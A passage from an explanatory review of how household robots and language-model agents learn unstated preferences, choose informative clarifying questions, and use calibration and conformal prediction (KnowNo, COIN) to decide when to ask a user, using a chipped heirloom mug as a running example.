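Huber and colleagues first tested the system on an invented log of one day in an office, with no perception errors. It answered all the ownership questions correctly. Without the records of people handling objects, it answered only 33% correctly, so knowing where people and objects had been was a poor substitute for knowing what people did with the objects. On three hours of footage from a sitcom, where the system had to recognise people and objects itself, it scored 84% on 30 ownership questions. Missed detections reduced its accuracy much less than mistaken identities did. It still scored 81% when the researchers deleted 40% of its detections, but only 50% when they swapped people's identities in half of the cases. A real robot using the system completed each of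 five navigation tasks in at least nine of ten runs, all in a single office.

This kind of learning is useful in a shared kitchen, where the robot could use it to work out that the blue mug belongs to a flatmate. It helps less in the running example, because the user owns all seven mugs. The records might show that she reaches for the brown mug even when clean white ones are closer. That would be some evidence of attachment, though she may just like its size.

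### Learning from earlier behaviour

Habits are easier to infer from behaviour than attachments because people repeat them. *Inferring the Unspoken*, by Xu, Yang and colleagues, introduces a benchmark of 290 household preferences in simulated rooms. In each test, a model sees three unlabelled episodes of a person's earlier behaviour, then receives a vague instruction such as "prepare an apple" in a new room. It has to work out which of the person's habits applies. The main experiments cover rules about where things go and how to handle them, and rules about the order of tasks.

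The table gives the percentage of preferences that two of the models named correctly. GPT-5.5 read an exact log of the person's actions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro worked from video.

| Preference | GPT-5.5, with episodes | GPT-5.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with episodes | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placement and handling | 92.5 | 82.0 | 63.3 | 31.9 |
| Order of tasks | 78.0 | 18.7 | 52.1 | 14.3 |

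GPT-5.5 could name 82% of the placement and handling rules without seeing the person do anything, so most of those rules were close to common sense. Watching episodes of the person's behavior added about ten percentage points. The order in which someone does things is much harder to guess, and nearly all of the model's success there came from the episodes.

The gap between the two models seems to come largely from the video. Even Llama 3 8B, a small and much older model, named 70% of the preferences overall when it read the logs, compared with 58% for Gemini 3.1 Pro working from video. Newer models will probably do better, but a robot in a real kitchen has only its cameras, so it will still have to work out who did what from the images.

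Xu and colleagues also found that models planned better when they first stated the preference they had inferred. For placement and handling rules, GPT-5.5's plans differed from the correct ones by 6.1 steps on average when it planned directly from the episodes, and by 2.4 steps when it stated the preference first. When it was given the true preference, the difference was only 0.1 steps, so the hard part was finding out what the person wanted, at least for these rules.

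An assistant can also store knowledge about a person and still act on common sense instead. In *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025), a user first tells a simulated robot what an object means to her, for instance that it was a graduation gift from her grandmother, and later gives it an instruction that makes sense only if it remembers. The older models in this test, including GPT-4o, were fairly good at recalling what single objects meant but much worse at applying routines. They tended to fall back on what people usually do, which could lead a robot to throw out a chipped mug its user wants to keep.

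### Where observation misleads

A robot shouldn't treat a mug's lack of display as permission to bin it. In the illustrative calculation, 20 of 1,000 mugs are special, and half of those stand apart. A robot that looked for mugs standing apart would find those ten, along with 49 ordinary ones, but miss the other ten special mugs. Being in a cupboard lowers the probability that a mug is special only from 2% to about 1.1%, which is still just above the break-even point for binning it.

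Records of use are no better at showing which stored things are special. An ethnography in Anthropology News describes a woman who has looked after her husband's wardrobe for decades, since he disappeared in the 1974 conflict in Cyprus. A robot that looked for the person who used these things would never see him. Huber and colleagues' robot might learn especially little about such a room, because it chooses where to go partly by how often people handle things there. In a 4.5-hour trial, it spent more time where it had seen people active.

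If the user borrows a neighbour's casserole dish and cooks in it every evening for two weeks, the robot sees repeated, recent, direct use by one person, which is its best evidence that the user owns the dish. Tan and colleagues left borrowing to future work, and Huber and colleagues acknowledge that it can leave ownership uncertain. Hashimoto and colleagues' system also considers people's roles in the household and a longer history of use, and asks when ownership is still uncertain.

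**Neglected heirlooms.** A dusty vase in the attic could mean that nobody cares about it, or that its owner can't face looking at it. Shah and colleagues' experiments show how an algorithm could get this wrong. When it greatly overestimated how long Alice had been in the room, it still learned what she wanted to avoid, but it got worse at learning what she wanted done. It inferred that if she had picked only two apples in all that time, she couldn't want apples much. In the same way, it would treat ten years of dust as evidence that the owner doesn't much care about the vase. But the owner also had ten years to throw the vase out and didn't. A robot should probably give that more weight than the dust, since people neglect plenty of things they would hate to lose.

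**New users and new homes.** On its first day, a robot has no record of anyone's behaviour. *Deco* (2026) describes a system that turns cherished objects into AI companions. It notes that these objects often have years of history from before the system arrived, and the system lets users supply that history themselves. A robot can observe the state of the home immediately, but that state may reflect somebody else's choices. Lipman's *Living with the Past at Home* describes people finding toys, coins and beads that earlier occupants left under floorboards and in attics. A user who moved in last week may not have chosen where anything stands, and keeping a mug for a week is little evidence that it is special to them.

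### The privacy price of watching

A robot has to watch someone every morning to learn that she always drinks from a particular mug. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) gives an example of a log a robot might keep to learn a person's routine. It records toothpaste leaving its holder at 6:20, the remote control moving to the sofa at 7:20, and milk, cereal and coffee coming out an hour later. Anyone who read a few weeks of this would know when she gets up, when she is away and when her habits change. Yet the log lists only "mug", so learning which mug she uses would take an even more detailed record.

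Huber and colleagues store text and numerical summaries of images instead of the images, at about 11 kilobytes per observation. This saves space, but the summaries can still identify people, so the researchers obtained consent from everyone the robot observed. They recommend clear consent procedures, access controls, and limits on what a robot collects and how long it keeps the data. Consent is harder to manage in a home than in an office study, because guests and children pass through, and a visitor may not know that the robot is recording who touches what.

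Deleting the records early would reduce the risk but also make the robot worse at its job. Huber and colleagues' system works out an object's owner from the records each time somebody asks, so it can change its answer when the object changes hands or new evidence contradicts the old. If it kept only its conclusion, a mistake about a borrowed dish would be much harder to correct. Shah and colleagues' method needs only one look at the room, so a household that refused continuous recording could still use it. But the robot would then have to judge the mug by its chip and its place on the windowsill, without ever having seen who drinks from it.

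## Choosing the question that reveals most about a person's preferences

If the robot can't tell from looking around the kitchen whether the mug matters, it can ask, and it would learn far more from some questions than from others. *Active preference learning* is a family of methods for choosing which question to ask. The system keeps a belief about what the person wants, estimates how much each possible question would improve that belief, and asks the one with the highest estimate. Most of this work comes from robotics, where the questions are usually about how a robot arm or a car should move.

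### How a choice becomes evidence

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that it is difficult for people to show a robot what they want or to score its actions. Few people can guide an arm with many joints along the path they have in mind, or put a number on an aggressive driving manoeuvre. Picking the better of two behaviours is easier, so preference-based methods learn from those choices instead.

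The reward function is a weighted sum of features, as in the earlier kitchen example. Each behaviour ξ has a list of feature values Φ(ξ), the person has a list of weights ω, and

R(ξ) = ω · Φ(ξ)

The robot knows the features and has to learn the weights.

A *choice model* connects the weights to the person's answers. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use the standard one:

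P(picks ξ₁ | ω) = exp(R(ξ₁)) / (exp(R(ξ₁)) + exp(R(ξ₂)))

If both behaviours have the same reward, the person is equally likely to pick either. If one is ahead by 1 point, the person picks it 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 points raises that to 95%. As in Shah and colleagues' model of Alice, mistakes are likely only when the difference in reward is small. After each answer, the robot uses Bayes' rule to shift its belief towards the weights that made that answer likely.

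### Two possible users and two questions

Suppose, as before, that the robot estimates a 24% chance that the user treasures the chipped mug, and that a clear windowsill scores +1 and losing a treasured mug scores −100. The robot can ask one question, either whether to bin the chipped mug or which side of the shelf the white mugs should go on. Whether or not the user treasures the chipped mug, they don't care how the shelf is arranged.

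Binning the mug is worth −99 to the user who treasures it, so she would practically always answer "leave it". It is worth +1 to the user who doesn't, so the model gives her a 73.1% chance of answering "bin it" and a 26.9% chance of answering "leave it". The robot should therefore assign "leave it" a probability of 0.24 × 1 + 0.76 × 0.269 = 0.444.

If she answers "bin it", the robot can be almost certain that she doesn't treasure the mug. If she answers "leave it", the probability that she does rises to 0.24 / 0.444, or 54%. It rises no further because a user who doesn't treasure the mug has only one point at stake, and in the model, users with so little at stake sometimes answer carelessly.

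Comparing questions requires a single number for how unsure the robot is. *Entropy* provides one:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is measured in bits: 1 for a belief split 50–50 between two possibilities and 0 for certainty. The robot's belief starts at 0.795 bits. The answer "bin it" would lower the entropy to 0, while "leave it" would raise it to 0.995, since 54% is closer to an even split than 24%. "Leave it" has a probability of 0.444, so the average entropy after an answer is 0.444 × 0.995 = 0.442 bits. The *information gain* is the expected fall in entropy, 0.795 − 0.442 = 0.353 bits. The shelf question has a gain of 0, because neither answer changes the robot's belief about the mug.

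For a question Q with answer q, the general formula is

I(ω; q | Q) = H(ω) − E[H(ω | q, Q)]

where E stands for the average over the possible answers. The same quantity can also be written as

I(ω; q | Q) = H(q | Q) − E[H(q | ω, Q)]

with the average now over the possible users. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty when she answers.

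| Question | Robot's uncertainty about the answer | Person's own uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin the chipped mug or leave it? | 0.991 | 0.638 | 0.353 |
| White mugs on the left or the right? | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A good question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give easily. A person could very easily say whether to wash the white mugs or smash them, but the robot would learn nothing from asking, because both possible users would give the same answer.

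### Why the earlier criterion chose unanswerable questions

Sadigh and colleagues had used a different criterion, called *volume removal*. Each possible set of weights is a point in a space, and each answer makes some points implausible. Their algorithm asks the question that should remove the largest volume of the space. They proved a bound on the number of questions the algorithm needs. In a driving task, it found the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions actively or didn't generate new ones.

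Bıyık and colleagues showed that this criterion can favour useless questions. It gives the highest scores to questions whose answers the robot considers equally likely. These include questions that divide the plausible users in half, but also questions that offer the same behaviour twice. They proved that a question with identical options gets the highest possible score, although its answer reveals nothing. In the kitchen, the volume-removal score is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers. That is 0.494 for the mug and 0.5 for the shelf, so the robot would ask about the shelf.

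Volume removal had worked in practice because computers rarely find the best-scoring question. They usually stop at one that scores higher than similar questions, which can be informative but can also be very hard to answer. Suppose a robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally plausible. Volume removal splits the range in the middle, so the robot asks the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, which look the same to her.

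### Easier questions, and when to stop

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain, which takes about the same amount of computing. Identical options now get the lowest score instead of the highest, because the score subtracts the person's uncertainty about the answer from the robot's, and the two are equal. In tests with simulated users, the robot learned faster with information gain in all four environments. It still learned faster when users could also answer "about equal", although that option helped volume removal considerably.

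They then tested both criteria on people. Fifteen participants compared behaviours of a simulated car and of a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 compared movements of a real Fetch robot reaching for a goal. Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each criterion, in random order without knowing which was which. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they were also significantly less likely to say they couldn't tell the options apart when answering information-gain questions, and they preferred the final behaviour the robot had learned from those questions.

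These results are good evidence that the questions were easier, but weaker evidence about personal preferences, because each participant began by ranking the robot's features, described in plain language. The ranking made the answers more consistent, but it also encouraged people to judge the behaviours by the features the robot already had.

The same paper gives a rule for when to stop. Each question has a cost c(Q), which might reflect the time it takes to answer. The robot finds the question with the largest value of I(ω; q | Q) − c(Q). If that value is zero or more, it asks the question, and otherwise it stops. The argument is that information has diminishing returns. On average, the robot learns no more from a question after asking others than it would by asking it now, so if even the best question isn't worth its cost now, a longer series won't be either.

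The proof compares stopping with asking a fixed number of further questions, but a robot doesn't have to fix the number in advance. Suppose each question carries a penalty of 0.4 bits. The mug question gains only 0.353 bits, so under the rule the robot stops. But if the user answered "leave it", a similar second question, such as whether to give the mug away, would gain 0.535 bits. A robot that asked the second question only after that answer would have an expected total gain of 0.590 bits and an expected total penalty of 0.578. The difference is tiny, but it shows that the rule can make a robot stop too early.

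The 2019 paper also stated that asking the best question at each step comes close to the best possible series of questions. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, keeps the stopping rule but writes that choosing questions by information gain doesn't guarantee this. This is because returns don't have to diminish when the robot can choose its next question based on the last answer.

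A bigger practical difficulty is that the burden of a question has to be measured in bits, and nobody knows how many bits a minute of the user's attention is worth. Bıyık and colleagues set this number so that the rule would take effect at about the point where learning levelled off for 100 simulated users. The rule then worked well for 100 other simulated users. A household robot has no such group to calibrate on, which is one reason to measure an answer by how much it improves the outcome rather than in bits.

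### Information that makes no difference

Another problem with information gain, raised by Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, is that it rewards a system for pinning down every weight, although many different weights lead to the same behaviour. If the user values the mug highly, the robot will leave it alone whether losing it is worth −100 or −300 to her. A robot that maximised information gain might still ask her several questions to find out which.

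Ellis and colleagues' alternative compares pairs of weight lists that would both remain plausible after an answer, and favours questions that make these pairs agree on what matters for the task. The designer chooses how to measure agreement, for example by whether both lists rank the possible behaviours in the same order. Ellis and colleagues report improvements of up to 85% over information gain in learning rewards that carry over to a new setting. The experiments used only simulated people, so they show that the method learns more from each answer but don't test whether people would find its questions easier.

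Informative questions can also give people the wrong idea about what a robot has learned. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, describe a robot that has learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. Its most informative question compares a low path that ends with the dishes stacked and a high path that doesn't, so the user concludes that the robot hasn't learned to stack dishes. Habibian and colleagues therefore also score questions by how well they reveal what the robot has learned. In the better question, both paths end with the dishes stacked and only the height differs. They found that robots using this combined score learned as quickly as robots that chose questions only for how informative they were.

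### Noticing what a demonstration left out

A robot can ask someone for a demonstration as well as asking her to compare behaviours. Bıyık recommends starting with the demonstration, since the robot can then ask about whatever remains unclear. In his study, many of the 15 participants struggled to steer the robot's arm, and people preferred a robot that had learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons to one that had learned from five demonstrations.

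A set of demonstrations can show where a question is needed. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) imagine a person teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. She keeps the cup upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies. Perhaps she doesn't mind how close the coffee gets to the laptop, or she minds but had too much else to think about.

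In their model, the probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

where φᵢ is a feature, θᵢ is the weight the person puts on it, and βᵢ is how much attention she paid to it while demonstrating. The weight and the attention appear only as a product. If the product is close to zero, the demonstrations can't reveal which of the two was small, however many of them the robot watches. Only new evidence can, such as a demonstration given while she is thinking about the laptop.

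The robot first measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares this with simulated demonstrations in which the demonstrator either did or didn't pay attention to the feature, and uses Bayes' rule to find the set of features she most probably neglected. It names these features in a fixed sentence ("I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for new demonstrations. When it learns the weights, it relies mainly on the new demonstrations for the features it named and on the old ones for everything else. In simulations with one neglected feature, this robot learned the true reward better than one that asked about features at random. With two neglected features it still did better, but by varying amounts.

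Merker and colleagues also ran a study in which 12 people guided a real Franka arm by hand. In the first condition, the robot only asked for more demonstrations. In the second, it first carried out its current plan so that people could see what was wrong, and in the third, it named the feature it was unsure about. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the learned reward fell by 0.018 in the first condition and by 0.016 in the second, and rose by 0.021 in the third.

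The improvement in the third condition depended on how the robot used the demonstrations. When it gave old and new demonstrations equal weight for every feature, the score fell by 0.017 there too. When the researchers applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Naming the feature seems to have helped mainly because the robot then knew what people were paying attention to. The explanations didn't significantly reduce participants' reported workload. Five people preferred the explanations, and another five preferred watching the robot's plan.

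The researchers made sure that the robot always named the right neglected feature, so the study didn't test whether it can detect such features in real people's demonstrations. Merker and colleagues found that even with the right feature named, people understood the sentence about the laptop in two ways. Some kept the cup as far from the laptop as they could. Others demonstrated a safe working distance, and so moved the cup closer than they had without the explanation. The sentence named a feature without making clear what the robot needed to learn about it.

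### Information gain in language-model agents

Language-model agents can ask questions in ordinary words, so they don't need a fixed list of features. But information gain is then much harder to calculate, because there is no short list of possible goals and answers to average over. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, avoid the calculation by training a small model to ask good questions. Their agent handles vague requests from simulated customers of a shop or an airline. After each of the agent's actions, the small model either asks the customer a question or stays silent.

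During training, the researchers know the customer's true goal G, written out as text. They score each question by how much the exchange raises the probability that the small model assigns to that text:

reward = (1/L) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

Here x is the conversation so far, Q and A are the question and the answer, and L is the length of the goal, included so that long goals don't count for more. Asking nothing scores 0, and a question that only adds clutter scores below 0, so the model learns to ask less often. The simulated customer reveals details only in response to specific questions. Otherwise, the model could have earned high scores by asking something vague and letting the customer explain everything.

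Deng and colleagues tested the trained model with five different agents. On average, it raised the share of tasks completed from 23.6% to 27.3% and asked 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model several times its size asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered the share to 23.0%. When the researchers varied the maximum number of questions in a separate test, success peaked at an intermediate limit and then levelled off or fell. This fits the earlier finding that forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question didn't help.

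The success rates are low partly because the agents are old. One agent completed only 18% of the tasks even when it received the customer's full goal at the start. With a vague request and the trained model's questions, it completed 17.8%, so the questions gave it nearly all the benefit of knowing the full goal.

The training method is hard to apply to the chipped mug because it requires a written statement of what the person really wants. If nobody has written "keep my grandmother's mug" in the goal, a question that uncovers this wish earns no reward.

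### When the feature is missing

The same difficulty is the main objection to active preference learning. An idiosyncratic preference may depend on something the robot doesn't represent, and no question about the features it does represent is sure to find it. The mug question worked in the example because one of the features was whether this particular mug was gone. Suppose the robot instead describes each mug by its colour, damage and location, and considers asking whether the user would accept an identical replacement. Both outcomes have the same features and so the same reward, as when the robot only counted the mugs on the windowsill. The choice model therefore predicts a 50% chance of each answer for every possible user, and the information gain is 1 − 1 = 0. The robot would never ask the question that would reveal the user's attachment to the mug.

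It may also draw the wrong lesson from the answers it gets. If the user chooses to keep the chipped brown mug, a robot with these features can only conclude that she likes brown things, damaged things or things on windowsills. It might then keep a cracked saucer and give away her grandmother's spotless sugar bowl. Each such answer would lower its entropy, and the stopping rule would end the questions once the robot was confident, even though it was wrong.

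The experiments provide little evidence of how often this would happen. Habibian and colleagues assume that the robot already knows the relevant features. Merker and colleagues told participants all four objectives in advance and reminded them before each condition. This made sense for studying attention, but it meant that participants could not bring preferences of their own.

One remedy is to give every object its own weight, as in the worked example. The robot can then represent attachment to any single object, but it can't infer anything about the sugar bowl from an answer about the mug. With forty objects, it again needs to ask forty questions, unless it can use clues such as a glued handle to decide where to start.

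The robot could ask an open-ended question, such as "Is there anything in here I should be careful with?" The user can then mention something that no designer thought of, and one question can cover the whole kitchen. But the user has to remember the mug at that moment, and the robot has to be able to act on the answer. "Be careful with Grandma's things" is useful only if the robot can find out which things those are.

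**Requested explanations.** If the user says "leave it" about the mug, the robot can ask why. An answer like "It was my grandmother's" directly supplies the missing feature and gives the robot a reason to ask about the sugar bowl. People's own reasons also made Patel and Chernova's predictions about household tasks considerably more accurate. However, the robot must already have asked about the mug to get this explanation, so asking for reasons can help it extend a discovery to other objects but can't produce the first discovery.

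**Features from language models.** Merker and colleagues note that language models can now propose features from a description of a task. A model could easily suggest that a mug might be a gift, an heirloom or a child's handiwork, but a camera can't show whether a mug is an heirloom, so the robot would still have to ask. Long lists are also a problem for methods that consider every combination of features, since the number of combinations grows from 16 with four features to about a trillion with forty.

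Merker and colleagues keep the list short by having GPT-5.2 judge which features matter. They prompt it to keep a feature only if "a typical human" would think that neglecting it often causes obvious problems, and to drop doubtful cases. This worked well for removing an apple and a fork from a task about carrying coffee. In the kitchen it would remove the grandmother's mug, because a typical human wouldn't mind losing it. A designer could instead ask the model for features that matter enormously to a few people, but this would produce a longer list and more questions that reveal nothing useful.

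A robot could also look for signs that its list is incomplete. If no set of weights makes a person's answers likely, she is probably responding to something the list leaves out. One odd answer isn't enough, because the choice model can treat it as a slip. But if the model gives a slip a 5% chance, the chance of two independent slips in the same direction is only 0.25%. Suppose a user has let the robot throw out every other chipped mug but twice refuses to part with one. The robot then has good reason to stop comparing options and ask her why.

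## Asking when the system is unsure

A robot whose list of features is incomplete could fall back on the cruder rule of asking whenever it is unsure what to do, which doesn't require anyone to list features or write a reward function. In the simplest version, a language model gives each possible action a confidence, and the robot takes the top action if its confidence reaches a threshold, say 80%, and asks otherwise.

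The confidence can come from the probabilities the model assigns to its next word, from how often it repeats an answer over many attempts, or from asking the model for a percentage. In each case, the threshold reflects the actual chance of being right only if the confidence is *calibrated*. For example, about 80% of the decisions a calibrated model makes with 80% confidence turn out right.

### How far confidence can be trusted

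Language models tend to be too confident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on several kinds of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap was widest on hard questions. For example, when guessing a stranger's age at death to within a year, the models stated 34% confidence but had about a 10% chance of being right. On the easiest tests, they were underconfident. Because the gap varies, a designer can't correct for it simply by raising the confidence threshold, which works worst on hard cases, where asking the user would help most.

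Models' stated confidence sometimes hardly follows their accuracy. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often the items models recommended were in the catalogue. Across twelve combinations of model and catalogue, the rate ranged from 39% to 99%, while average stated confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100. A confidence threshold tuned on one catalogue could therefore fail badly on another. Newer models can show the same pattern. In a chart-reading quiz in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated about 98% confidence, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%.

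Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to personal preferences in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*. They gave small language models a person's earlier likes and dislikes of comments on a Luxembourgish news site and had them predict the next one. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, was right 54% of the time, compared with 59% for a formula based only on how often the person had clicked "like" before. The model's average confidence was 75% when it was right and 72% when it was wrong, so no confidence threshold could have separated right predictions from wrong ones. After the researchers trained it on about 57,000 reactions from other users, its accuracy rose to 76% and its confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly. Training can therefore fix poor calibration where such data exist, but an assistant in a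 kitchen would collect them much more slowly than a news site does.

The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant is part of the cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this training. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 6 percentage points to 22. The trained models were also 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's, depending on how confidence was measured. A designer can use this by presenting the robot's plan to the model as somebody else's before asking how good it is.

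The best models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, and the best two were as well calibrated as a human volunteer. Five scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Some questions were about things a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On these, the models usually stated about 25% confidence, which was if anything too low. That is encouraging for the chipped mug, whose history is just as unknowable. However, the models could tell from each question that there was something to know, and a robot looking at a chipped mug gets no such hint.

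### From past cases to a cut-off

*Conformal prediction* is a method that outputs a set of candidate answers which contains the true one at a chosen average rate. It doesn't need calibrated confidences, because it sets its cut-off from past cases. For the kitchen, with invented numbers, it works like this:

1. The designers collect *calibration examples*, which are situations where somebody has recorded the right action. Suppose they have 99.
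2. They give each example a score, equal to 1 minus the confidence the model gave to the right action. If the model gave it 30%, the score is 0.7, and a high score means the model did badly.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate ε, here 10%, and sort the n scores from low to high. The score they need is in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, which is the 90th. Suppose it is 0.85. The cut-off for confidence is then 1 − 0.85, or 15%.
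4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action to which the model gives at least 15%.
5. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

If the model assigns a probability of 70% to throwing away the chipped mug, 20% to leaving it and 10% to washing it, the set contains the first two options, so the robot asks which the user wants. If the model assigns 97% to washing a white mug, the robot washes it without asking.

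The guarantee is

P(the right action is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

and the reason is simple. Put the new situation together with the 99 old ones. If it is the same kind of situation, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Nothing in this argument depends on the model being any good. A worse model produces larger sets, and the robot asks more often.

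The argument depends on the new situation being of the same kind as the old ones. If the 99 examples came from students' flats, the guarantee does not apply in the kitchen of a widow who has lived in her house for fifty years. Some methods can correct for such differences, but *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) points out that they require either information about how the new cases differ or feedback on past decisions. Feedback is unreliable here because a user may not notice for months that a mug is gone.

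### KnowNo and the short list of actions

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, first applied this method to robots that plan with language models. In their system, KnowNo, the model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, and KnowNo uses the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option. This avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on sentence length.

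*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, contrasts KnowNo's rule with an uncalibrated confidence threshold. KnowNo also uses a threshold, but sets it from data and applies it to every option instead of only the best one. So with a 15% cut-off, a robot that is 60% sure of one action will go ahead if the other 40% is spread thinly over many alternatives, but will ask if one alternative has most of it.

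In an office kitchen, a real robot using KnowNo chose an acceptable plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. The comparison method added options in descending order of confidence until their combined confidence reached a target. When the target was set to give the same rate of acceptable plans, the robot asked for help in 81% of trials. Without help, its plans were right 62% of the time.

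A second experiment is closer to the problem of unstated preferences. A robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and sweets, but its instructions revealed only some of these tastes. KnowNo finished 74% of the trials correctly, against 38% without help, but to do so it asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials.

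The language model in these experiments, PaLM 2, is very old, and a better one should need less help. KnowNo met its guaranteed target even with GPT-3.5, a worse model that favoured the last two letters whatever they stood for, though the help rate was 86%. Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the model itself to produce smaller sets, and *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses conformal prediction to help a robot choose between the three options in its title.

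Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration examples, which took an hour and a half to label for single decisions and about four hours for tasks with several steps. They suggest that a robot could collect such examples from its user, but that is a lot to ask of someone at home. The guarantee that the task will be completed also assumes that the person answers correctly, and that the robot has seen everything relevant and can physically do what it plans.

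### COIN and the owner of the cup

Hashimoto and colleagues applied conformal prediction to ownership in COIN ("context-aware ownership inference with interaction"). Their robot has to identify who owns each object in a home so that it can later obey requests such as "bring me my cup".

For each object, a language model (GPT-4o) receives each person's role and occupation, a summary of who has used the object and how recently, and the objects that are nearby or look similar, along with any known owners. It scores each person from 0 to 1 as a possible owner. The scores don't have to add up to 1, because two people can own the same thing. Conformal prediction, set to 80% coverage, then turns the scores into a set of plausible owners.

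The robot asks about the most uncertain object first. It offers the one or two most likely owners and "someone else" as options, and the user can answer in her own words. The model then uses her answer as evidence to score the remaining objects again.

The system is meant to ask only when an object has several plausible owners, but the published algorithm also asks in other cases. It measures uncertainty as 1 minus the average score of the plausible owners, so it can ask about an object with only one plausible owner if that person's score is middling. It stops asking only when its uncertainty about every object is as low as it was for the most certain 5% of the calibration examples.

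Hashimoto and colleagues tested COIN in a simulated home with 34 objects and a family of three: a father who works in an office, a mother at home and a son at primary school. The log covered 3,425 events over a week. The main measure was *subset accuracy*, the share of objects for which a system identifies exactly the right owner or owners. The table shows averages over ten trials.

| Method | Evidence | Questions | Subset accuracy |
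|---|---|---|---|
| COIN | use history, family background, answers | 28.4 | 0.988 |
| ActOwL | common sense, answers to questions chosen by information gain | 19.7 | 0.674 |
| Most frequent user | use history | 0 | 0.647 |
| Most recent user | use history | 0 | 0.588 |
| COIN without questions | use history, family background | 0 | 0.574 |
| Language model alone | location and appearance of objects | 0 | 0.182 |

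COIN reached an excellent accuracy of 0.988, but the robot asked about 28 of the 34 objects to get there. Without questions, COIN did slightly worse than the rule that an object belongs to whoever uses it most. A robot that asked about 28 objects at random, accepted the answers as correct, and guessed the other six as well as COIN does without questions would score about 0.93. Most of the improvement therefore comes from asking so many questions, and COIN's method adds only about two correct objects out of 34. The context did save some questions, since COIN needed 33.3 without the family background and 32.5 without the use history.

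COIN's advantage over the simple rules came from borrowed and shared objects. When only the owner used an object, both rules were always right and COIN scored 0.98. When several people owned an object, both rules scored 0.11 because they can select only one person, while COIN scored 1.

COIN asked some unnecessary questions, including ones about the sofa and the bed, which most people would assume the family shares. It also assigned the son's cup to the mother because its guesses about other objects supported the wrong answer. The simulation provided a complete log and accurate family background, but a robot in a real home can't count on having either.

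COIN's 80% guarantee is only that the set includes at least one true owner, because COIN scores each calibration example by the true owner it was most confident about. Hashimoto and colleagues write as though the guarantee covered all the owners. If two sisters inherited their grandmother's mug, the set might name only one, and a robot that relied on it could get permission from the wrong sister.

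### Twenty heirlooms in a thousand objects

The most serious objection to using conformal prediction in a home is that it guarantees coverage only on average. Suppose a house contains 1,000 objects, 20 of them heirlooms, and the robot's prediction sets must include the right answer for 95% of the objects. The robot could miss all 20 heirlooms and still meet that target by covering 950 of the other 980 objects, or about 97%.

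A miss occurs when the system's set of likely actions leaves out the right one. This happens when the model gives the right action little confidence, as a model that has learned what most people want will do for anything that looks like rubbish but isn't. Some misses are harmless, because a set with two wrong actions still leads to a question, and the user can reject both. But for a chipped mug that the user wants to keep, the set is likely to contain only "bin it", so the system wouldn't ask.

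Plant identification shows how uneven coverage can be. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) used photographs of 1,081 species, a few very common and most rare. With a target of 90% coverage, the sets averaged only 1.57 possible names. But for 421 species, the set included the right name at most half the time.

One remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each group, which gives each group its own guarantee. On the plants, this left no species below 50%, but the average set grew to 780 species, too many to help someone identify a plant. Similarly large sets would make a kitchen robot ask about everything.

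The sets grow because rare groups have too few examples. With n labelled heirlooms, a 95% guarantee uses the score in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, so it needs at least 19 heirlooms. With 18, the formula gives the 19th position, which doesn't exist, and the only safe course is to treat every object as a possible heirloom. If 2% of objects are heirlooms, finding 19 means labelling about 950 objects. Even with 19, the cut-off depends on the single worst example, and about one time in twenty the true coverage would be below 85%.

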